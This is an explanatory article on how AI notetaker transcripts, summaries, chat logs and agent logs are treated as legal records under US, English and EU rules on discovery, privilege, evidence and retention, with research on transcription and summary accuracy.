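# AI-generated transcripts, summaries and agent logs as legal records and evidence

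## What records do AI tools create, and which legal rules apply to them?

Software now writes many of the records that people in organisations used to write by hand, along with many that did not exist before. An AI notetaker, which joins or listens to a meeting, produces a recording, a transcript or a summary. A chatbot leaves a chat log, which stores the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks in other software with little supervision. It leaves an agent log, a time-stamped record of what someone asked it to do and what it read, did and produced. In a lawsuit, an opponent can demand such records and use them against the organisation that holds them. Auditors, regulators and safety teams also want these records, because without them nobody can check what an AI system did.

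### A meeting about a faulty door

A hypothetical company makes and services elevators. Customers report that a door sensor sometimes misses a person standing in the doorway, and the company holds a one-hour video meeting about the fault. Its engineers and service manager attend, along with an engineer from the sensor's supplier. After 45 minutes the supplier's engineer leaves, and the company's in-house lawyer joins to advise on whether to warn customers. An AI notetaker runs the whole time and afterwards emails its output to everyone on the invitation. The company secretary writes minutes, and the managers approve them a week later. On the evening of the meeting, an AI agent reads the task list in the notetaker's summary and changes the maintenance schedule so that technicians inspect the doors every six months instead of every twelve. Four months later a door injures a passenger, who sues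 the company in US federal court.

By then the company's one hour of talk has left five records.

| Record | What it contains | Who probably holds a copy | How it compares with minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Sound, and usually video, of the full hour | The company and the notetaker's vendor | Keeps every remark, with tone and pauses |
| Automatic transcript | The speech as text, produced by speech-recognition software without a human typist, with speaker names and times | The company, the vendor and everyone on the invitation, including the supplier | Close to word for word, and nobody has approved it |
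| AI summary | A shorter account written by a language model, with a list of tasks | The same people, plus anyone to whom they forwarded it | Selective, as minutes are, but a model made the selection |
| Approved minutes | Who attended, what they decided and perhaps the main reasons | The company | |
| Agent log | The instruction, the files the agent read, the old and new inspection intervals, and the time of each step | The company and perhaps the agent's vendor | Covers an action after the meeting and none of the discussion |

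Minutes record decisions and leave out most of the discussion that led to them. The secretary here might write that the meeting considered reports of sensor failures and agreed to halve the inspection interval. The transcript might show an engineer remarking that the team "saw this last spring and let it go". That remark is more useful to the passenger's lawyer than all of the minutes, because it suggests that the company knew about the danger. It could also mislead, because the engineer may have meant a different sensor or the software may have transcribed the remark incorrectly.

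White & Case's 2025 client alert *When every word is recorded* describes much the same set of records from a single meeting and notes that opponents and regulators may rely on whichever version is most detailed. Approval makes the minutes the authoritative account within the company of what the managers decided, but it does not give them priority in court as proof of what an engineer said.

The company also doesn't control every copy. Vendors often store notetaker output on their own systems, and outside participants may forward the copies they receive by email. When an outsider hosts the meeting and runs the notetaker, the company may have no say over the recording. The law firm Foley & Lardner raises this last risk in *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation*.

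### Following the transcript through a lawsuit

The transcript can raise five legal questions: whether the company must keep it, whether the company must preserve it for a lawsuit, whether the other side can obtain it, whether privilege protects it, and whether a court will admit it at trial. The answers are independent. For example, a company that is free to delete a transcript may later have to preserve it for a lawsuit, and a judge may order the company to hand over a transcript that is never admitted at trial.

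**Retention.** A retention rule is a law or policy that fixes how long an organisation keeps a record, whether or not anyone sues. Statutes and regulators set these periods for particular industries and kinds of record, and company policy covers the rest. The federal rules of procedure and evidence don't set any. White & Case and Foley & Lardner both warn that AI transcripts and summaries may count as business records under retention rules. Neither cites a court decision, and much depends on how the rule is worded. In the elevator company, the summary is more likely than the transcript to count as a business record, because the agent changed the maintenance schedule based on it.

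**Preservation.** Once an organisation reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records. This is called the preservation duty, and the internal instruction that puts it into effect is a litigation hold. Suppose the notetaker deletes transcripts after 90 days. If nobody at the company had reason to expect a suit in that time, the deletion does not breach this duty, even though the accident in the fourth month makes the transcript valuable. If a customer had already threatened to sue over the sensor, the company should have switched the deletion off.

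Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have preserved. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose text appears in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal Judicature, governs spoliation of electronic records. The rule applies where a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery. It might therefore not apply to the company if the supplier still has a copy in its inbox. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm. The most severe measures, such as an adverse inference (an assumption that the lost record would have hurt the party that lost it), require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information.

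Retention rules are separate from the duty to preserve evidence, but breaking a retention rule can hurt a party accused of failing to preserve evidence. According to *Rule 37(e)*, another Judicature article, a court may infer intent when a party knew of an independent duty to keep a record, usually complied with it and then disregarded it. If that duty exists to protect people like the plaintiff, a breach may also lead the court to conclude that the party should have foreseen the lawsuit. If a safety regulation required the elevator company to keep fault reports to protect passengers, the injured passenger could use both arguments.

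**Discovery.** Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. The material need not be admissible at trial. Under Rule 34, a party may ask to inspect, copy, test or sample documents and electronically stored information in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and the other side must normally respond within 30 days (e-Discovery Team, *Rule 34*).

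A company will usually count as having "control" of an AI notetaker's transcript if it has a contractual right to fetch it from the vendor's servers. The supplier is not a party to the passenger's suit, but the passenger can seek its copy by subpoena under Rule 45, which Rule 34 cross-references. The request can also reach metadata, the data about a file such as its creation time and editing history. *Metadata and Issues Relating to the Form of Production* (The Yale Law Journal, 2006) treats metadata as discoverable on the same terms as other electronically stored information. A transcript's metadata could show who corrected a speaker's name, and when.

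**Privilege.** Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared by or for a party because of expected litigation. In the elevator meeting, the claim to attorney-client privilege is strong only for the last 15 minutes. Before that, engineers were discussing a fault, and the lawyer's later presence does not make that discussion privileged. A work product claim is even harder to support, because the notetaker ran as it would at any other meeting and was not turned on in anticipation of a lawsuit.

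Then the notetaker emailed the full transcript, legal advice included, to the supplier's engineer. This may have waived the privilege, meaning its protection was lost, as usually happens through disclosure to an outsider. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits waiver, including for some accidental disclosures by a party that took reasonable care and acted promptly to correct the mistake. But in the text of the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the provision on accidental disclosures applies only to those made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it doesn't cover an automatic email sent to a business partner months before any suit. The general law of privilege determines that email's effect. In a civil case based on state law, as a passenger's injury claim normally is, Rule 501 makes that the state's privilege law.

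**Admissibility.** Evidence is admissible if the court will let a party put it before the judge or jury. A transcript must clear several rules.

- Rule 901 requires authentication: enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what its proponent says it is.
- Rule 902 lists records that need no outside proof of this. They include output of an electronic process that gives accurate results, if a qualified person certifies it.
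- Rule 801 defines hearsay: a statement from outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts.
- Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless a rule or statute lets it in, and Rule 803 lists exceptions, including one for records that a business regularly makes and keeps.
- Rule 702 admits expert testimony only if the party offering it shows that it more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods.

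The hearsay rule does not bar the engineer's remark about last spring, because Rule 801 does not treat an employee's statement about a matter within the job as hearsay when an opponent offers it against the employer. That provision does not cover the supplier's engineer, who does not work for the company. But if the supplier's engineer testifies that the sensor never gave trouble, and the transcript shows the same person admitting in the meeting that it did, the passenger can now use the admission to prove the fault. Under the old wording of Rule 801(d)(1)(A), that was possible only if the witness had made the earlier statement under penalty of perjury, for instance at a hearing or deposition. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition from 1 December 2026. An inconsistent earlier statement now qualifies if the person who made it testifies and faces cross-examination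 about it, which makes transcripts of ordinary business meetings much more useful at trial.

Agent logs fit the hearsay rules less well. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and an entry that software generated by itself is not a person's assertion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules, reaches a similar result for a different reason. It reasons that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee is concerned about reliability instead. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI output, but it is less clear that it applies when a party offers the output without an expert. The committee drafted a Rule 707 to close that gap and received mixed public comments. In May 2026 it postponed action in favour of a new draft and further study, so the existing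 rules apply for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

### Why the old rules cover new records

Existing rules can cover AI-generated records because they depend on how a party stores information, not on what produced it. Rule 34 at first covered "documents" and "things". Its drafters added data compilations in 1970 and, in 2006, electronically stored information, on an equal footing with paper. The 2006 committee note, which e-Discovery Team reprints, explains that they avoided a precise definition so that the rule would be "flexible enough to encompass future changes and developments". The rule lists sound recordings among its examples. It covers automatic transcripts and agent logs without naming them, because they are data stored in a medium from which someone can retrieve it. Similarly,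 the House Judiciary Committee text of the evidence rules says that any reference to written material includes electronically stored information. States have followed the federal model. In a 2008 note, for example, the Maine Judicial Branch says that parties can obtain electronic information in discovery whatever the storage medium or retrieval method.

Courts in two early decisions about chat logs did not need a special rule for AI. The trial lawyers Cox and Dabdoub, in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (2026), describe both as discovery and privilege cases that happen to have AI facts. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York refused to protect documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with the chatbot Claude and later sent to defence lawyers. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California accepted that prompts which reflect a lawyer's thinking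 are work product, but ordered a party to disclose prompts and outputs from an investigation that the party planned to use as evidence. Both rulings come from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

A company policy therefore cannot exempt a record from discovery. Foley & Lardner advise companies to label reviewed records "official" and to mark AI output as supplementary. The labels may help persuade a court that the minutes are the better account, but the unofficial transcript is still electronically stored information in the company's control. Even when a record is covered, whether a party should produce it, and in what form, are separate questions under the 2006 note. Under the same note, the right to test or sample does not create a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems. The passenger can request the agent log with some confidence, but has much less reason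 to expect a chance to run experiments on the agent.

A company's policy can control whether a record is created in the first place. Rule 34 applies to stored information, so live captions that disappear without being saved leave nothing to request later, and a notetaker that is never turned on produces no transcript. Unless another law requires the record, a company concerned about having to produce it in a lawsuit can choose to record less.

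### England and civil-law Europe

English courts call the corresponding stage disclosure. Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules defines a document as anything in which information of any description is recorded, so AI transcripts and logs count as documents. The main difference is that a party under an order for standard disclosure must make a reasonable search and list the documents that help or damage its case, without waiting for the opponent to ask for them by category. In the larger business courts, judges tailor the search to the issues in dispute, but a party must still disclose adverse documents that it knows about.

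Civil-law countries such as Germany and France have no general discovery stage. Each side proves its case mainly with its own evidence, though a judge may order a party to produce a particular document that its opponent has identified. A passenger in Munich would therefore first have to learn that the transcript exists. European Union law has widened access to evidence in some fields, including product liability. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets a claimant who makes a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.

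## How accurate are automatic transcripts and AI summaries?

The most damaging line in the elevator company's transcript quotes an engineer as saying that the team "saw this last spring and let it go". If the engineer actually said that the team "didn't let it go", the software dropped one word and turned a defence into an admission. Such errors are more likely with some speakers and microphones, and when people often talk over each other. Proving one later depends largely on whether anyone kept the recording.

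### How speech becomes a transcript and then a summary

Speech-recognition software identifies the sounds in a recording and picks the most probable sequence of words for them, using patterns from the transcribed speech in its training data. When a speaker mumbles or breaks off mid-sentence, those patterns can outweigh the sounds. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, found that the system they tested tended to produce grammatical, predictable sentences even where the speaker had not. These changes are often harmless, as when "for long time" became "for a long time", but the system also reversed a speaker's meaning by turning "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that".

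A meeting transcript must also show who spoke. In a common design, one program recognises the words, another groups stretches of audio by voice, and the software matches words to voices by time. Speakers are easier to tell apart when they join a video meeting from their own computers, because each has a separate account. When people share a conference-room microphone, the software has to separate them by voice alone.

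A language model then writes the summary, usually from the transcript and without the sound, so it has no independent way to correct a misheard word. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, which write notes of medical visits, on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into the clinical note and the other carried 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through most often, with one scribe repeating 8 out of 10 and the other all 10. These were a human interpreter's errors, but a speech recogniser's errors also reach the language model as ordinary text.

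### What the word error rate measures

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. It compares the automatic transcript with a careful reference transcript made by a person, and counts substitutions (S, a different word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word). It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

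An hour of talk at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so an error rate of 5% means about 450 errors. Many will be trivial, such as "going to" for "gonna", but the rate counts them the same as errors that could decide a case. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I was at home". "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error in four words, so all three have an error rate of 25%. "I was home" is harmless, but "He was at home" gives the alibi to someone else and "I was not at home" contradicts it.

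Omitting "didn't" from the transcript of the elevator meeting would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. A transcript that kept the word but had 400 trivial errors would be better evidence. The basic error rate also ignores speaker labels, so it could be 0% even if the transcript attributed every remark to the wrong person.

### Error rates in recent tests

The lowest published error rates come from standard test recordings. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, had an error rate of about 4.4% on 25 November 2026. The top system's error rate was about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

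Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's open-source recogniser Whisper, on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional British accents. The recordings should have been easy to transcribe, since they were made in a quiet room with a neck-worn microphone and one voice at a time, but errors still affected about 10% of the content. The study had no comparison group with a standard accent, so it can't show how much of the gap between this result and the leaderboard results is due to accent. An earlier comparison by Harrington (2023) did find more errors for West Yorkshire speakers than for speakers of standard southern English.

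Most of the substitutions (88.5%) changed the meaning, though not always in a way that would matter. The more worrying ones are the 26.5% of all substitutions that changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the words spoken. Based on the study's totals, that is about 210 plausible mistakes in roughly 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute.

Meetings are harder still to transcribe. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested commercial transcription services on 129 real office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room, and then repeated the test with added noise. The researchers included their own system, so they had a stake in the comparison. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on nearly 33 hours of recordings with 2 to 14 speakers. The recordings were chosen to cover difficult conditions,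 so the results are probably worse than they would be for an average meeting.

| Speech | Systems | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test recordings | Best on the public leaderboard | About 4.4% | Harrington and colleagues |
| Regional British accents, one speaker at a time | CrisperWhisper | About 10% | Harrington and colleagues |
| Office meetings, one device in the room | Four commercial services | 30–39% | Vispute and colleagues |
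| The same meetings with added noise | The same four services | 36–50% | Vispute and colleagues |
| Varied recordings with several speakers | Seven systems | 22–40% | He and colleagues |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. Harrington and colleagues counted a misheard phrase of several words as one error, which lowers their figure. The standard measure, by contrast, can count errors when people talk at once merely because the transcript puts their words in a different but equally valid order.

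Overlapping speech causes much of the difficulty. Within the same recordings, He and colleagues found that word-recognition error rates were 27 to 39 percentage points higher for remarks that others talked over for at least half their length than for remarks that nobody interrupted. The commercial-grade recogniser described in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) mostly deletes overlapped speech instead of garbling it. It recovered only about 18% of the words of whichever speaker it treated as second. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) found that short interjections are especially likely to disappear. In a lawsuit, a manager's quick "no" or "right" might be the only evidence that the manager objected or agreed.

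Overlapping speech matters more in some meetings than in others. It made up about 3% of the meeting audio in the data for the Greek-English recogniser, but about 30% of the speech in the office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used.

### Words under the wrong name

Speaker errors can be worse than word errors, because they can attribute one person's admission or promise to somebody else. In MS-Bench, the seven systems usually detected speech when people talked over each other, but they assigned only 31–63% of the overlapped speech to the right person. The more alike two voices were, the more often the systems confused them, even without overlap. Poor sound mainly caused errors in the words and had little effect on which speaker they were assigned to.

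A transcript with a low word error rate can still attribute words to the wrong speaker. Vispute and colleagues also used a measure that counts a correctly recognised word as an error if it appears under the wrong speaker. On the office meetings without added noise, the services ElevenLabs and Deepgram had similar word error rates of 30.4% and 31.7%. On the stricter measure, ElevenLabs had an error rate of 33.6% and Deepgram 55.1%.

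Some notetakers also try to recognise the same person from one meeting to the next. The 129 meetings involved twelve people, whom the commercial set-ups split into between 14 and 75 identities. A search of the archive for everything one engineer had said could miss remarks filed under another identity.

### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes write fluent text that has no basis in the audio, which researchers call hallucination. The best-known evidence dates from 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues reported invented content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading, and hallucination was more common in recordings with long pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recounts that result along with a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, who gave Whisper large-v3 audio with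 no speech in it. The transcripts should have been blank, but the model produced text for 40.3% of the clips, often a subtitle-style phrase or an applause marker. Because these clips contained only silence and noise, the rate for a normal meeting would be much lower.

CrisperWhisper was designed to reduce this problem. In the British recordings it made only one error of this kind, transcribing a fifteen-word remark twice. But it still produced words in 57 of the 69 places where the researchers could not make out the speech, and it skipped the other twelve without marking a gap.

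Speech recognisers built differently from Whisper may fail in ways that are easier to notice. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed a late processing stage in two such systems. This produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs contained fluent invented text. Because the disruption was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often these systems invent text in ordinary use. All seven systems in MS-Bench produced some repetitive or otherwise degraded output.

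### Errors in summaries

Summaries are harder to grade than transcripts because a good summary leaves out most of the conversation. For medical notes, the review *For the record* distinguishes between a transcript, which should match what people said, and a note, which requires judgment about what can safely be omitted. Some summary errors are still clear. A scoring guide in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds, including reversed negations and dropped qualifiers. If an engineer says that the sensor "may have failed" and the summary records that it failed, the company appears to have known more than it did.

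*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scored three OpenAI models' summaries of 114 meetings, mostly city council sessions and White House press briefings. The researchers work on Cisco's Webex. The summaries left out little, and the best model scored 0.942 out of 1 for coverage. Accuracy was much lower, with a best average of 0.583 and no statistically significant difference between the models. Language models drafted the reference accounts, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in those accounts, and the models tested are about a year or more old. The paper also reports that, in commercial use, Cisco's monitoring flagged 254 of 2,178 meetings over 30 days for noisy, low-quality transcripts, which would be poor material for any summary.

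The results for medical visits vary widely. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Each vendor ran its scribe on the same two simulated visits, and medical professionals checked the notes.

- Nine scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
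- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each scribe makes such mistakes. The evaluators also didn't watch the vendors produce the notes, so the vendors could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

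The error rate was much lower on a narrower task in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, where a scribe that used video as well as sound took simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. In one of those errors, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of the staff surveyed in an outpatient trial of another scribe had seen hallucinations. Because this figure counts staff rather than notes, the error rate per note could still be low. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are common in existing clinical documentation, so human records are an imperfect standard too.

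There is less evidence about accuracy in legal settings, even where these tools are heavily used. In England and Wales, probation staff use the government tool Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise meetings with offenders. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts more than 1.2 million summarised meetings between October 2025 and July 2026. Harrington and colleagues point out that the ministry's published data include an estimate of time saved but no measure of accuracy.

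### Catching an error later

The usual safeguard is human review. Ontario doctors have guidelines telling them to check each note, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had done so. Reviewers also miss errors. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. The researchers, who have extensive training in phonetics, also missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. Reading a transcript while listening influences what the listener hears, so for a disputed sentence it is safer to have someone write down what they hear before they see the automatic version.

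Software can help a reviewer decide which parts of a transcript to check. Many speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigned to it. Low scores flag doubtful passages, but a fluent mistake can still score highly. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting invented text in Whisper's transcripts. Methods that examined only the text became less reliable without a correct transcript for comparison. The best single method used the model's internal activity while it processed the audio, and a saved transcript does not contain that activity.

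Readers can catch mistakes that the language model introduced in a summary by checking it against the transcript, but they usually need the audio to catch mistakes in the transcript. A listener can check whether a "didn't" is missing, compare voices, or notice speech that the software skipped, such as the eleven seconds (about 50 words) it dropped in the British test. A different recogniser can also process the recording. Combining the Greek-English system with a second model reduced the word error rate on overlapping speech from 53% to 38%.

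When the government announced a trial of Justice Transcribe for Crown Court transcripts, the Law Society of England and Wales made its support conditional on keeping the audio, Canadian Lawyer reported in 2026. Many organisations keep only the text, and some medical scribes delete the audio soon after they produce the note. If the elevator company does the same, the engineer can still testify to having said "didn't", and colleagues may remember the remark, but nobody can play the sentence back. The recording might also prove that the transcript was right, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to keep it.

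## How long must transcripts and summaries be kept when no lawsuit is expected?

No general US law makes a private company keep the recording of an ordinary meeting. If the elevator company expects no lawsuit, it may delete the recording, transcript and summary unless an industry retention rule covers them. Most retention rules predate AI notetakers and depend on what a record contains and how the organisation uses it, so it matters little which tool produced the record. A few newer laws apply specifically to AI, including a California statute that makes police keep the first AI draft of a report and the EU's AI Act, which imposes log-keeping duties.

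If the company secretary uses the transcript only to write the minutes, it serves as rough notes, and most rules would let the company discard it once the managers approve the minutes. But if the service manager tells technicians to look in the transcript for the list of doors to inspect, it becomes a maintenance instruction, and the company should keep it for as long as it keeps other maintenance instructions. An automatic deletion setting would treat both cases the same because it deletes files by age.

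Minimum periods vary widely between settings.

| Setting | Main rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US broker-dealers | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three years for business communications, six for core accounts such as ledgers |
| US federal agencies | Federal Records Act and approved schedules | Depends on the record; some drafts and short-lived notes can go as soon as they have served their purpose |
| California employers | Civil Rights Council regulations | Four years for data from automated employment decisions |
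| US hospitals | Medicare rules and state law | Five years under Medicare rules; ten years after discharge in Washington State, and longer for some children |

### Broker-dealers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, regulate broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Under Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers must keep communications that relate to their "business as such", including memos between offices, for three years. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), they must keep the records in an easily accessible place for the first two years.

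An AI summary of a client call that one employee emails to another is a business communication under any interpretation. Prompts are harder to classify. Saurack (2026) notes in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that neither regulator has said whether they count as business communications.

Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses* (2026), imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which turns out to lack key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. By then the prompts are gone. The firm could argue that it didn't have to keep them because typing a prompt is like entering a search query or a spreadsheet command, which firms don't normally keep as communications, and because a compliance procedure isn't part of the firm's "business as such". But FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells the public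 as the firm's own communication, and prompts go to an outside company whose staff may read them.

The point about outside staff is weak, since search engine queries also go to another company's servers. The "business as such" defence also has problems, because in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument from Arete Wealth Management, which had not kept text messages about compliance and outside sales. The best argument for keeping prompts is the rule's purpose, which is to let examiners see how a firm reached its decisions. In Diamond and Sheridan's example, the chat log is the only record of that.

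Official guidance does not settle the question. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that recordkeeping rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. As monitoring advice, it also suggests that firms might store prompt and output logs "for accountability and troubleshooting", but it does not rule that the logs are records. Saurack advises firms to treat AI exchanges tied to customer information as records by default.

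A firm that ignores this advice probably faces little immediate risk. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC under the current administration is unlikely to seek large penalties over prompts, and Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the agency is considering changes to the recordkeeping rules. But a prompt typed in late 2026 would still be within a three-year retention period when the next president takes office in January 2029.

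Rule 204-2 generally requires investment advisers to keep the records it covers for five years. The law firm Cooley notes that the rule's definition of a record includes "transcribed information of any type", which is broad enough for AI notes and transcripts. But an adviser must keep a transcript only if it falls into one of the categories the rule lists, such as written communications about investment recommendations.

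### Public bodies

In August 2026, the National Archives issued detailed guidance for US federal agencies, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. An agency has to look at what happened to the material afterwards, including whether staff relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system.

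A meeting summary is likely to be a record if it goes to colleagues or serves as the official account of the meeting, but notes that one employee keeps as a memory aid probably aren't records. An agency's log of all its employees' AI use need not be a record, but the part that security staff capture to investigate an employee becomes one. When staff use AI to search for documents in answer to a freedom of information request, their prompts may also belong in the request's file, because the agency may later have to show how it searched.

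An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two categories allow quick disposal:

- A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for legal or financial purposes.
- An intermediary record is one that the agency uses to create a later record, and it can be destroyed once the later record exists.

A transcript used only to draft minutes fits the second category well. When AI drafts a final report, the report has the same retention period as any other report of its kind.

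The guidance is less clear about whether a chatbot's answer is a record when an official acts on it but never saves it. The official's reliance on the answer counts towards treating it as a record. But the National Archives lists prompts and outputs as likely records only where the agency captured and saved them, and says that an agency has not necessarily "received" material held on a vendor's platform. Each agency decides for itself whether such an exchange was worth preserving, so one that reads the guidance narrowly could take a chatbot's advice on a public decision and keep no trace of it.

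State laws can reach further. Washington State's Public Records Act covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, whatever its form. In 2025 a reporter used the act to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in the cities of Everett and Bellingham. In Britain the same year, New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. These laws govern access to logs that still exist. Separate retention schedules govern how long an agency keeps a log, and many let staff discard drafts and short-lived notes once they are no longer useful. Officials can therefore lawfully delete some prompts that the public could have requested, provided nobody has already requested them.

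### Employers

Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, has regulated software that makes decisions about hiring, promotion or other employment benefits, or helps a person make them. Employers must keep the software's input data and results for four years from the date the record was made or the date of the employment decision, whichever is later. The general federal minimum for personnel records is one year.

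Under these rules, if software scores the transcript of a job interview, the employer must keep both the transcript and the score. The rules don't normally cover the transcript of a weekly team meeting, but they do if a manager feeds it into a tool that rates employees for promotion. Employers can bring a meeting transcript under the rules almost by accident. Thomas and Pregasen (2026), in *AI Meeting Assistants*, report that some notetakers measure how long and how fast each person speaks, and can turn the results into engagement scores or performance ratings. They recommend switching these features off unless the employer has a documented need for them.

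### Medicine and the Washington ruling

An AI scribe typically produces a recording, a transcript and a draft note. The note that the clinician signs becomes part of the patient's medical record and must be kept for as long as that record. Rules on medical records rarely mention the recording, transcript or draft. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends keeping a medical record that contains only clinical reasoning and evidence, and a separate system record that shows how the provider managed the AI.

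One of the first court rulings on this material came from Washington State in 2026. In March, an AI scribe listened to a telehealth visit between Gail Renee Raphael and her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic, their last visit according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* Raphael wanted the recording, and the dispute over access went to court.

The judge decided that she had no right to the audio. Washington law generally lets patients see and copy their health information, but a provider may refuse if it compiled the information and uses it solely for certain internal purposes, including administrative ones. The judge found that the audio fit this exception and likened it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's (AMA) article *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA had filed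 a brief urging this result.

The comparison with handwritten notes is reasonable given the audio's purpose, and it matches the treatment of a transcript used only to draft minutes. It is weaker given the audio's content, because a recording has everything the patient said, not just what the doctor chose to write down, and can prove the finished note wrong. Without the audio, a patient who suspects a mistake like the wrong drug names in the Ontario tests has little evidence.

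The ruling is also narrow because it comes from a trial court and depends on the wording of one state's statute. The exception covers only information that a provider uses solely for the listed purposes, so a clinic that replayed the audio to decide on treatment would have a weaker claim to the exception. A patient's right of access also doesn't limit what a court can order in a lawsuit. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance warns doctors that stored audio of a visit could cause them even more trouble in discovery than the electronic data plaintiffs already request.

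### Laws that favour deletion

American retention rules mostly set minimum periods, while European data protection law also sets a maximum. The storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. A meeting recording is personal data because it identifies the speakers. If an organisation records a meeting in order to write the minutes, that purpose normally ends when the minutes are approved.

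The organisation can keep the recording longer if a statute requires it or if it needs the recording for a legal claim. It must be able to justify the longer period, and a vague worry about being sued one day would hardly justify keeping a recording of every meeting. The United Kingdom has kept the same principle. California's consumer privacy law similarly bars larger businesses from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. A California employer could have to keep a scored interview for four years but delete the recording of an ordinary staff meeting much sooner.

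Consent laws apply earlier, when someone switches the notetaker on. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows recording if one participant consents. California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, which makes class actions attractive. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three suits that test how these laws apply to AI companies.

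The notetaker in *Chamberlain v. Granola* captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the call. The plaintiff argues that people who don't know about the software cannot consent to it. Granola offers notices to other participants, but according to the complaint, the customer has to turn them on. The federal one-party consent rule does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the complaint alleges that breaking California's privacy law is such a wrong. If courts accept that argument, a customer's consent would do little to protect the vendor in states that require everyone's consent.

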